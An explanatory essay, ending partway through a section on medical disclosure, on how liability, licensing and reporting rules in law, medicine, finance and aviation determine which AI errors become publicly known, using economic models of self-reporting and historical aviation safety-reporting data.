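# How liability and licensing regimes determine which AI failures surface first

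## Who is answerable for an AI error in medicine, law, finance and aviation

Professionals in medicine, law, finance and aviation use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, read scans, score borrowers and sort maintenance data. Outsiders learn of only some of the mistakes these systems make. An error *surfaces* when it becomes known beyond the people who made or encountered it. For that to happen, someone has to notice the error, trace it to the AI, report it and release the report. Liability rules, which decide who pays for harm, and licensing rules, which decide who may practise, affect each of these steps by giving people reasons to look for errors, admit them or keep quiet. Because these rules differ between fields, the number of known AI failures in a field depends partly on its laws.

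Suppose an AI tool writes one false sentence into each of four American documents. A brief for a federal court cites a case that does not exist. A patient's record contains advice to continue chemotherapy that the patient is not receiving. A credit file shows a default by another person with the same name. An airliner's maintenance record lists a valve as replaced by a mechanic, but the old valve is still in the aircraft.

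### The court brief

A lawyer who signs a brief is answerable for its contents, whoever or whatever wrote them. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in the federal trial courts, requires a lawyer's signature on every filing. By presenting a filing, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Richmond (2025) observed in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without giving this much thought. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the District of Kansas, shows the danger of that habit. One of the five lawyers who signed had taken citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and two of the others had not read the papers. The court found that all five had broken the rule,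 because no signer can delegate the duty of inquiry to a colleague and good faith is no defence.

The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adapted, addressed generative AI in July 2024 in a non-binding ethics opinion. Formal Opinion 512 applies lawyers' ordinary duties, including competence, confidentiality, candour to the court and supervision of staff, and concludes that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Courts have mostly kept their existing rules too. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a special rule for generative AI and decided it did not need one.

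A false citation can make the client lose the argument, and it wastes the opponent's and the judge's time. All of them can check it, because the brief is public and cites a source anyone can look up, and the opponent also has a motive to do so. In the Kansas case, Overstock's lawyers attached a table of the bad citations to their reply, but the judge learned of the problem only months later because the docket entry gave no sign of it.

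Opposing lawyers do not always check each other's citations. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, the government's brief did not mention two invented cases in the other side's papers. One of the lawyers responsible for those papers found the invented cases while preparing for oral argument. His colleague told the court that they were typographical errors, and he conceded that AI use was possible only after repeated questions from the judges. Both lawyers later said AI use was "more likely than not". The error was therefore known well before its probable cause, which was never confirmed. Some courts now rebuke lawyers who fail to check the other side's citations, according to the ABA Journal.

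The Ninth Circuit wrote that a lawyer who discovers such an error should immediately tell the court and the opponent, and disclose where it came from. The correction then appears on the public docket, where journalists and researchers can find it. *LNU* is already listed as *Incident 1571* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Court records are less open in England, where someone who is not a party to a case generally needs the court's permission to see documents beyond the formal statements of each side's case and the judgment.

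### The patient's record

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, clinicians described catching "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft cardiology note after a patient had talked about a history of cancer. The same tool turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care.

If this had happened in an American hospital and the cardiologist had missed it, the line would have entered the record under the cardiologist's name. The federal *Condition of participation* for hospitals (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) requires the person responsible for a service to authenticate each entry, and the hospital to keep the record confidential. The error would put the patient at risk, perhaps years later and in another clinic, because other clinicians copy signed notes and software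 summarises them. Klang (2026) argued that small errors can compound along the way.

After a clinician signs the note, the patient is the outsider most likely to notice a problem. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, cites American data in which one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, a San Diego man says he learned from his notes that an AI scribe had recorded his visit. He is suing and wants his record amended.

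Patients can ask a hospital to correct their records without filing a lawsuit. Under the federal privacy rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), the hospital normally has 60 days to answer, and it may refuse if it judges the record accurate and complete. If it agrees, it links a correction to the entry and makes reasonable efforts to tell people who may have relied on the old version. No regulator receives a copy as part of this procedure.

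If the patient comes to harm, the law of *professional liability* applies. It requires licensed professionals to pay for harm caused by their careless work, and in medicine it is usually called malpractice. The patient has to prove four things, which Unutzer lists in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*: the physician owed a duty of care, the physician breached it, the breach caused the injury, and the law gives damages for that kind of injury. One example is surgery on the wrong part of the body because of a bad note. A court can find a practice careless even if it is common. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

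A malpractice claim over an AI note can succeed only if the scribe makes a serious error, the physician misses it, the note falls below the standard of care, and harm follows. Malpractice law therefore does not cover the line that the cardiologists caught, or a false line that harms nobody. Unutzer thinks the full sequence is unlikely in any single case. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though such suits are slow and some may be under way.

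The scribe's maker could also face a claim. *Product liability* is a maker's or seller's duty to pay for harm from a defective product, such as an infusion pump that delivers ten times the dose the nurse entered. *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability rules in health care, treats the maker's liability as to some extent residual when the AI only assists a clinician. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a planned separate directive on AI liability in early 2025.

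Makers of medical devices also have a *reporting duty*, a legal obligation to tell an authority about certain errors or harms. For instance, if a device may have contributed to a patient's death, its maker must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A tool that only drafts notes is probably not a device, because Congress removed much administrative and record-keeping software from the definition in 2016. In that case, nobody has to tell the FDA about the chemotherapy line.

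The hospital may well investigate the error itself, but it may not disclose its conclusions. *Privilege* is a legal rule that keeps a document out of court proceedings. A 2005 federal statute, for example, gives this protection to an analysis that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organisation. A patient's lawyer can therefore obtain the medical record but may never see the hospital's own account of what went wrong.

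### The credit file

A credit bureau compiles a credit file from what lenders send. No individual signs the file, and the bureau and the lenders answer for it as companies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires the bureau to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and to investigate entries that consumers dispute, usually within 30 days.

The consumer who is refused a loan or charged a higher interest rate because of the error is also the person best placed to spot it. The refusal is often the first sign, since a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it. The consumer sees a stranger's default on the report but can't tell whether a clerk or a matching algorithm put it there. The bureau can delete the entry without finding out either, so the AI's part can stay hidden even after the consumer and the bureau know about the error.

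Banks answer to their supervisors, the public agencies that examine them, for the models they use. Supervisors expect a bank to document its models and have them tested by people who did not build them. The examiners' findings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them without the agency's permission. In Britain, rules for senior managers also make a named executive answerable to the regulator for each important area of a bank's business.

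Much of this checking takes the form of an *audit*, which compares how a system performs with how it should perform. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, explain the usual labels. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, as when a bank's internal team tests its lending model. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines the product, and in a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does. The third-party label doesn't guarantee independence, because the auditor may depend on the company for its fee, access and permission to publish.

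Even a public body with no such ties misses errors it does not test for. The US government's regular tests of face recognition did not break results down by demographic group until outside researchers had done so. Raji and colleagues write that, in the later official figures, the rate of mistaken matches for Asian and African American people was as much as 100 times the rate for white men.

### The maintenance record

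In aviation maintenance, a person again signs for the work, and whoever approves it records a description, the date, their signature and their personal certificate number. For the most safety-critical jobs at an airline, someone other than the mechanic who did the work must inspect it. The people at risk are the passengers and crew, possibly many flights later. They have an advantage over borrowers and patients because an inspector can check a false record against the aircraft itself by opening the panel and looking.

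Aviation also relies heavily on *certification*, the official approval of a product before anyone may use or sell it. An aircraft model needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly it, and the approval covers the software on board. Kierans and colleagues write that the main standard for that software, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, which lets the authorities audit it. None of this applies to the writing assistant on a tablet in the hangar, because it is not part of the aircraft.

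An airline must report listed kinds of failure, malfunction and defect to the FAA. If the old valve fails in flight, a report will probably follow. If a colleague notices the false entry the same evening and corrects it, the error is a *near miss*, one that could have caused harm but did not, and the list may well not cover it. The mechanic can still send a voluntary report to a system run by NASA, which removes names before passing anything on. In return, the FAA waives its penalty for an unintentional violation, on certain conditions. This is a *reporting immunity*, a promise that the person who reports will receive less punishment or none.

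A 2014 European law goes further and requires individual aviation staff, including mechanics, to report specified occurrences. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) takes it as one model for overseeing AI because authorities share the reports across organisations. The paper acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since AI capabilities change fast and people disagree more about what to measure in an AI system than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

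### Licensing a person and certifying a product

*Licensing* is official permission for a person or firm to practise, and the authority that grants it can withdraw it, as when a state medical board suspends a physician. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that many professional statutes place the duty on a registered human, and that a firm can deliver the service only through that person. The AI cannot hold the registration, so whoever signs the work is answerable for the AI's errors. The paper adds that once a tool outperforms people at a reasonable cost, the duty of care may require professionals to use it, and they will still be answerable for the outcome.

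A licence certifies a person's judgment, so it is an odd fit for work done by someone else's software. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licensing regimes have "no vocabulary" for what the credential asserts in such a case. Aviation at least certifies pilots and aircraft separately. A pilot's certificate shows that a person can fly, a type rating shows that they can fly a particular kind of large aircraft or jet, and a type certificate covers the aircraft itself.

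This affects which failures surface because discipline against a licence holder reaches only one user. If a court suspends a lawyer, other lawyers can keep using the same faulty chatbot, and the order may record much about the lawyer but almost nothing about the software. An approved product, by contrast, has a file describing what it should do. A design fault in one copy is probably in all of them, so the authority has good reason to collect reports from every user, and it can ground or recall every copy. None of the four tools in the example clearly needed such approval. Each reached its user as ordinary office software, and its errors are covered mostly by rules about the people and firms around it.

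| Sector and document | Who signs | Whom the error harms | Who can check | Who must report | Where the report sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: court brief | Every lawyer whose name is on the filing | Client, opponent, court | Opponent, judge, any reader of the docket | The lawyer who learns of the error, to court and opponent | Public court docket |
| Medicine: patient's record | The clinician responsible for the service | Patient | Clinician; patient, by reading the notes | Device makers, to the FDA, for certain harms; for a note-drafting tool, probably nobody | Confidential patient record; privileged hospital files; FDA files for devices |
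| Finance: credit file | No individual; lender and bureau answer as firms | Consumer | Consumer, lender, bureau, supervisor | Nobody, for a single wrong entry; the bureau must investigate a dispute | Bureau's dispute file; supervisor's confidential file |
| Aviation: maintenance record | The certificated person who approves the work | Passengers and crew | Second inspector, next mechanic, FAA | The airline, for listed failures and defects; in the EU, individual staff as well | FAA files; NASA's files, without names, for voluntary reports |

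## What economic theory predicts about finding, reporting and hiding errors

Several people stand between an AI error and any official record of it, and each of them can let the matter drop. The number of errors that reach the record is a product:

recorded errors = uses × error rate × chance that someone notices × chance that they trace the error to the AI × chance that they report it

Each probability applies only to the errors that got through the previous step. A system's *exposure* is the number of times it is used, and calculating an error rate requires this number as well as a count of errors.

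Suppose, using invented numbers, that two professions each use the same AI system a million times and it errs in 1% of uses. That makes 10,000 errors in each profession, of which people notice 30%, or 3,000. In the first profession, they trace 80% of those to the AI and report 90% of what they trace, so 2,160 errors go on record. In the second, they trace 10% and report 5% of what they trace, so only 15 go on record. Someone comparing the two records would think the system was 144 times safer in the second profession.

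Because the rates multiply, a single reform also has a limited effect. If a promise of immunity raised reporting in the second profession from 5% to 90%, the number of recorded errors would rise from 15 to 270. Another 2,700 errors that people had noticed would remain unrecorded because nobody had connected them to the AI.

Records can mislead readers about which kinds of error are most common, as well as how many errors there are. A *fabrication* is output that invents a source, fact or event, and an *omission* is output that leaves out something important. Suppose a system commits 1,000 fabrications and 4,000 omissions, but one in five fabrications is recorded and only one in 200 omissions is. The record will show 200 fabrications and 20 omissions, so readers will think fabrications are the more common problem. If the record is a bank examiner's confidential file, outsiders won't see either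 kind of error.

### Reporting one's own error

Consider a mechanic who realises that an AI writing assistant put a false entry into a record he signed. Let *r* be what it costs him to report the error, counting punishment, embarrassment and time. Let *p* be the chance that someone else will find it anyway, and *s* the penalty he then faces. If he cares only about his own costs, he reports when

r < p × s

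Suppose a person who hides an error faces a $10,000 penalty if it is discovered, and the chance of discovery is 5%. Hiding the error then costs him $500 on average, so if reporting it costs $2,000, he keeps quiet. He would report it if immunity cut the cost of reporting to $200. He would also report it if inspections raised the chance of discovery to 30%, because hiding it would then cost $3,000 on average.

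Raising the penalty is a less reliable way to encourage reporting. With a 5% chance of discovery, a $50,000 penalty raises the expected cost of silence to $2,500, so the mechanic reports if doing so still costs him $2,000. But if the authority punishes people who come forward as harshly as people it catches, reporting costs at least the full penalty, and raising the penalty makes silence more attractive unless discovery is certain. At the same 5% chance, reporting costs at least $9,500 more than silence when the penalty is $10,000, and at least $47,500 more when it is $50,000.

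People also report errors because they worry about the aircraft or the patient, a motive the rule leaves out. The rule is still useful for predicting what happens when the law changes *r*, *p* or *s* and people's consciences stay the same.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models the choice between reporting a harmful act and hiding it. Individuals in the model know whether they have committed the act and are risk-neutral. The authority pays to examine some of them, and its examinations are always accurate. Kaplow and Shavell show that the authority can offer anyone who confesses a reduced penalty equal to *p × s*, the probability of being examined times the full penalty. Offenders expect to pay the same as before, so the same people commit the act, but now they report it. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine them.

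Suppose 100 of 1,000 technicians break a safety rule. The authority inspects 10% of all technicians and fines violators $10,000, so it finds about 10 violations. It then reduces the fine to $1,000 for anyone who comes forward, which equals the expected fine for staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people tell the truth when the two are equal, so all 100 violators come forward, and the authority inspects 10% of the remaining 900. Inspections fall from 100 to 90 and recorded violations rise from about 10 to 100, although technicians break the rule as often as before. A jump in reports after a change in penalties is therefore poor evidence that people are making more errors.

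In this model the authority has to keep inspecting, because if *p* falls to zero, nobody has a reason to accept even a small fine. Under complete immunity, anyone who gains from breaking the rule can break it, report it and pay nothing. This is a good reason to limit immunity to unintentional violations, as the American aviation scheme does. Kaplow and Shavell say their results carry over to acts that only sometimes cause harm, with people reporting the harm when it happens. But people can only report what they know about, so even generous immunity won't get a doctor to report a false line in her note that she never spotted.

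### Deciding whether to look

A company may prefer not to know about its errors. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a company's AI tool has a flaw that will cause $1 million of harm, so the expected harm is $40,000. A repair costs $50,000, so it isn't worth making without knowing whether the flaw exists. A $20,000 test would show this, and the company would then pay for the repair only 4% of the time. Testing and repairing as needed costs $22,000 on average, well below the expected harm, so society is better off if the company tests.

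Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so this company compares $22,000 with $40,000 and runs the test. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took too little care, so whether it tests depends on what the court counts as care. If the court asks only whether the company acted sensibly on what it knew, the company can skip the test, make no repair and owe nothing. If the court also asks whether the company should have tested, ignorance is no defence and testing is cheaper.

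In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that strict liability leads parties without insurance to gather the socially best amount of information. They bear the full cost of both accidents and research, so minimising their own costs also minimises the total cost to society.

That requires victims to sue and companies to be able to pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, another paper by Shavell, treats the failure of these two conditions as the main weakness of liability. In the example, if only half the victims sue, the company expects to pay $20,000 for the harm. The test and any repair cost $22,000, so it won't look for the flaw, even under strict liability.

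### Monitoring inside a company

A company also has to decide whether to monitor its own staff. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, studied companies that are strictly liable for wrongs their employees commit. Monitoring reduces such a company's liability by discouraging some wrongs, which Arlen and Kraakman call the deterrent effect. It also increases liability by making the remaining wrongs easier for the authorities to find, which they call the liability enhancement effect. The authorities can subpoena the company's records, and its managers may come under pressure to hand over what they know.

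In their numerical example, five employees commit wrongs if the company doesn't monitor, and the authorities detect each wrong with probability 1/5. If it does monitor, only three employees commit wrongs, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2. With a fine of *F* per detected wrong, the company expects to pay:

- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring

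So the company won't monitor, and a larger fine only strengthens its reasons not to. Monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to three but raises the expected number detected from 1 to 1.5, so a company that monitors looks worse on record than one that doesn't.

The result depends on the numbers. If monitoring instead reduces the wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one to 1/3, expected fines fall from F to two-thirds of F, and the company will monitor if that costs less than the saving. It will still monitor too little, because it saves only a third of one fine while society avoids three wrongs.

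Arlen and Kraakman distinguish such monitoring from prevention, which makes wrongs rarer without making them easier to detect. Strict liability works well for prevention. If their argument holds for AI, a strictly liable hospital would willingly pay for a more accurate scribe but might hesitate to log all the scribe's mistakes. The fit is imperfect because they wrote mainly about deliberate misconduct. They extend their conclusions to accidents where strict liability governs the underlying activity, whereas malpractice liability requires carelessness.

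One remedy is to make the company liable only if it failed to monitor. If the fine in the first example is twice the cost of monitoring, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay one fine, while a company that monitors spends half as much and owes no fine. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed system, in which a company that monitors and reports pays a reduced but still substantial penalty. Under either system, a court has to be able to tell whether the monitoring was adequate.

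Another possible remedy is to bar the authorities from using a company's own findings against it. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust such a promise, since investigators would have to ignore what they had learned and rebuild the case from other evidence. A broader privilege, like the one for hospitals' safety analyses, is more credible. It encourages companies to look for errors, but the findings stay confidential.

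A company may also announce monitoring that it never carries out. If employees believe the announcement, the number of wrongs falls to three even without monitoring, and a strictly liable company that skips the monitoring expects to pay only three-fifths of a fine. Employees can work this out too and may stop believing the announcement. A published policy of checking AI output is therefore weak evidence to outsiders that anyone checks it.

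### Telling customers about risks

A law that forces companies to disclose what they know about their products' dangers can discourage them from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show why in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, companies start out not knowing how dangerous their products are and can pay to find out. Customers understand the companies' incentives but can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or none. A company that finds a serious danger can therefore stay silent and pass for one that never tested. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, which makes testing less attractive.

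An example in their appendix illustrates the size of the effect. A product that costs nothing to make causes $4 of harm with probability 0.8 and $6 with probability 0.2, an average of $4.40. Nine in ten customers value it at $5 and the rest at $7. If disclosure is mandatory, customers know that a silent company hasn't tested, and it can charge them all 60 cents. A good test result raises the price to $1. After a bad result, only the tenth of customers who value the product at $7 will buy, also at $1, so the company makes 10 cents per potential customer. Testing therefore brings in an average of 82 cents per potential customer, compared with 60 cents without it, so it is worth 22 cents.

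If disclosure is voluntary instead and 50 of 100 companies have tested, about 40 get good results and publish them, while 10 get bad results and stay silent, like the 50 that never tested. The average harm among the 60 silent companies is about $4.67, so each can charge 33 cents. A good result still raises the price to $1, but a bad one no longer lowers it, because the company can hide it. Testing is therefore worth about 53 cents, more than twice as much as under mandatory disclosure. More companies will test and customers will see more good results, but the bad results will stay hidden.

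Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either disclosure rule can be better for society when companies aren't liable. They reach the same conclusion for negligence, because in their model companies take the required care and never have to pay. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference. Customers know they will be compensated for any harm, so they don't need to know the risk, and companies build their expected payments into the price.

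This changes if customers can reduce the harm themselves, for instance by taking a drug with food. A strictly liable company then wants to warn them, provided customers who ignore reasonable precautions lose their compensation. Many AI errors are like this. For example, a lawyer who knows that a chatbot invents cases can look up each citation. Another assumption is that the state can often find out what a company knows, using subpoenas and testimony under oath. Without those powers, mandatory disclosure would be close to voluntary.

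### Does liability expose errors or bury them?

In theory, liability exposes errors because the prospect of compensation gives victims and their lawyers a reason to find out what went wrong. In an American lawsuit, they can get the company's files through *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Insurers also have reason to demand care, because they pay many of these claims.

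Legal discovery turns every internal test into possible evidence. If the court judges care by what the company knew, a company that found a flaw and delayed the repair is in a worse position than one that never looked. Liability can also make employees less willing to write things down. A company that faces a strong claim can settle before the documents become public. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2005 paper by Daughety and Reinganum on companies that use settlements to hide how harmful their products are.

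Much of the disagreement depends on who can find the error. If the victim can find it and trace it to the AI without the company's help, the company gains little from ignorance, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it a good reason to find the error first. If the only proof is in logs the company may choose not to keep, liability can discourage it from keeping them. The optimistic case also holds only if victims' losses are large enough to justify a lawsuit and defendants can pay. The pessimistic case is strongest where a company gets no credit for looking or reporting, and weaker where courts treat a failure to test as carelessness in itself.

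### Predictions

1. Errors that an opponent can check cheaply will surface first. Suppose it costs $30 to look up a citation, one brief in 100 contains a fake, and exposing it is worth $20,000 to the other side. Checking then brings in $200 on average, so it pays. A patient has similar reasons to check a clinical note but usually has no recording of the visit to compare it with. The prediction concerns the order in which errors surface. Opponents will still miss some cheap checks, as the government's lawyers did in *LNU*. It would fail if errors that are costly to check, and that nobody profits from exposing, reached the public just as early.

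2. Immunity will raise reports of minor errors most. For a small slip that harmed nobody, punishment may be the main cost of reporting, and immunity removes it. For a serious error, the person may still face a lawsuit from the victim and the loss of a career, which a regulator's promise doesn't cover. Many serious errors are also so visible that people report them anyway. If reports of serious and minor errors rose in the same proportion after a grant of immunity, this prediction would be wrong.

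3. Certification will move the discovery of failures to before release and out of public view. A developer that needs approval has to run tests, and the failures go into its own files or the regulator's. The public sees a product from which those faults are mostly gone. It will mainly encounter failures that the tests didn't cover, because regulators know less about a product's risks than its maker does. Polinsky and Shavell mention an American rule that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Frequent public failures of certified products under the very conditions that the tests covered would count against the prediction.

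4. Errors that are visible only in aggregate will surface last. Suppose a lending model approves 50% of applicants from one group and 45% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Each refusal looks ordinary by itself. It takes about 800 applications from each group before the gap is twice as large as the typical effect of chance, and usually only the lender or its supervisor holds that many. *Drift*, a model's loss of accuracy as the people or conditions it meets change, is similarly hard to see in a single case. These errors should come to light mainly through audits and research, often long after they began. Evidence that individual complaints regularly reveal them early would contradict this.

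5. Harsher penalties without a discount for reporting will reduce voluntary reports, even if they make people more careful. The count of reported errors would then fall for two reasons at once, and the count alone could not show how much of the fall came from safer work. Separating the two requires a measure of errors that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as random inspection. If voluntary reports held steady or rose after such an increase while the chance of discovery stayed the same, the simple reporting rule would be missing something important.

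## What happened to error reporting when penalties changed

Aviation authorities and hospitals have changed the penalties for human error several times, and some counted reports, lawsuits or errors before and after. These counts are only a rough check on the economic predictions, because none comes from a controlled experiment and other things usually changed along with the penalties.

### Immunity for near midair collisions

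In the 1960s, the FAA learned that many pilots didn't report near collisions because they feared punishment for breaking a rule. From January 1968, it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision. The FAA circular *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the promise through 1971, and then the agency let it lapse. In the replacement circular, *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the agency still asked for reports and said it would respond with corrections rather than discipline.

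According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the number of reports fell so sharply after the immunity ended that the FAA gave up the scheme. If so, pilots cared about the formal guarantee and put little faith in a promise of leniency. But the evidence is thin, because Eisenbraun gave no counts and relied on testimony to Congress from supporters of immunity. The FAA also withdrew its postage-free reporting form on the day the immunity ended, which made reporting less convenient.

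### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

NASA's voluntary reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA ASRS, 2026) reports that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and just missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

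The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975 and waived discipline for people who used it, but few did. Many pilots distrusted an agency that could suspend them, and most aviation organisations opposed the programme. A year later the FAA handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and Eisenbraun writes that the volume of reports rose about tenfold. Both versions offered immunity, so people seem to have cared about who received their reports as well as whether they had immunity. The aviation organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, which may explain part of the rise.

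NASA protected reporters by removing their names from all reports except those of accidents and crimes, which it passed to the authorities with the names attached. An analyst could phone the reporter for details before detaching the strip bearing the name and sending it back as proof of filing. To win the industry's support, the FAA also agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. The designers expected 2,000 reports a year and received more than 5,000. NASA now generally receives over 10,000 a month, mostly from pilots. In February 2026, mechanics sent 260 of the 8,846 reports.

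Under the original rules, one report protected everyone involved in the incident. FAA head Langhorne Bond objected that people could break a rule in front of witnesses and still escape punishment. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while immunity had blocked 116 more. John Burton, chair of the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, replied that the agency had caused much of the problem itself. In about 28% of the blocked cases, for instance, it had not asked NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed.

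A 1979 compromise narrowed the immunity to the person who files the report. The FAA can still record a violation, but it imposes no penalty if the reporter meets certain conditions. According to Flying magazine, the violation must be inadvertent, the reporter must file within ten days, and the FAA must not have found another violation in the previous five years.

Eisenbraun thought the number of reports might not fall after this change, because everyone involved in an incident now needed to file separately. That makes the total a poor test of the new rules. Two pilots and a controller who once relied on a single report might now file three, so the total could rise even if people reported fewer incidents. A fair test would count separate incidents, but Eisenbraun gave no such figures.

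### Denmark's 2001 law

In 1997, before people who reported aviation incidents in Denmark gained immunity, the freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of their reports. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007). Christensen mentions no change in penalties, so the prospect of publicity seems to have been enough to put people off reporting.

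Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. It required aviation staff to report safety occurrences, barred the authorities from prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports, and made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports. After two years, reports about flight operations had risen by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year in early 2007, so the increase lasted.

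It is hard to say how much of this increase came from immunity, because the law also made it illegal not to report. Part of it may have been a recovery. If flight reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level. Denmark's experience still fits a wider pattern that Dekker and Laursen describe, in which reports increase greatly when a system becomes confidential, and drop or even stop when court proceedings could expose the people who file them.

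### More errors or more candour?

Error reports can rise because people make more errors, notice more of them or admit more of them. In autumn 2002, for example, the Danish authority ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. Recorded incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Christensen interprets the figures as a gradual improvement. The campaign probably made pilots more willing to report at first, and the later fall could mean that they flew more safely or lost interest in reporting.

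Independent detection can separate these explanations. Suppose hospital staff report 100 errors one year and 200 the next. Each year, inspectors also examine the same number of randomly chosen cases. In the first year they find 50 errors, of which staff had reported 10. That is a reporting rate of 20%, so the 100 reports imply about 500 errors in the whole hospital. In the second year, there are two simple possibilities:

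- The inspectors again find 50 errors, but staff had reported 20 of them. The reporting rate has doubled to 40%, and 200 reports still imply about 500 errors.
- The inspectors find 100 errors, and staff had reported 20 of them. The reporting rate is still 20%, and 200 reports imply about 1,000 errors.

The method assumes that inspectors are as likely to find an error that staff did not report as one that staff reported. If unreported errors are harder to find, the true total is higher than the estimate.

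Officials can also lose reports after people submit them. In 1981, the US government fired most of its air traffic controllers after a strike, and the FAA then cited a falling number of near midair collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never entered the database. Moore (1987) explains in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA logged a report only after investigating it, and that some reports never reached headquarters. The agency later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589, which changed the increase between those years from 5% to 24%.

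Even the corrected near-miss counts measured danger poorly, because a pilot could report any encounter that felt too close. Collisions are much harder to hide. Near-miss reports had risen every year since 1982, but there were 24 collisions in 1985, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

A rise in air traffic control errors around 2010 provides a better test, because machines were detecting some of them. Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, such as three miles, and the FAA counts an *operational error* when a controller's actions let them get closer. Recorded errors rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. By then the FAA had a confidential programme that let controllers report errors without punishment and was introducing software to detect errors around airports. The agency attributed most of the rise to better reporting.

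The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) disputes the view that a new willingness to report explained the national increase in recorded errors. Errors rose by 39%, from 353 to 489, at the centres that guide high-altitude traffic. More willing reporting cannot easily explain that rise, because those centres had used automatic detection for years. The FAA had also revoked a waiver that let aircraft land closer together in Southern California. It then reclassified 147 landings as errors, which made up 23% of the national increase.

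The high-altitude centres and the reclassified landings account for 283 of the 653 additional errors. The other 370 came from airport towers and the facilities that handle approaches and departures. If real errors there had risen as fast as at the centres, they would account for about 340 of the 370, leaving only about 30 for better reporting. That assumption may well be wrong, because the facilities do different work. The centres' figures also reflect more than the number of real errors, because better radar and voice replay made errors easier to confirm, and the FAA became stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's faulty readback of an instruction.

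Reports of the most serious errors rose only from 37 to 43, or 16%. One would expect this if immunity mainly encourages people to report minor errors, but the numbers are small and the reclassified landings may have inflated the less serious categories.

Many errors that controllers admitted never reached the official count. About half of the reports in their confidential programme described events that were missing from the FAA's main database and unknown to local managers. Some managers had an interest in keeping the count low. At Dallas/Fort Worth, investigators found that managers had deliberately recorded controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as non-events. Automatic detection still depends on people, because FAA staff have to review the software's alerts, and they investigated only the closer encounters.

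### Disclosure and lawsuits in medicine

In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation when its own investigation of a malpractice claim found an error. When it found none, it explained why and defended against the claim. By February 2003, it was also using reports from staff, patients and families to look for injuries.

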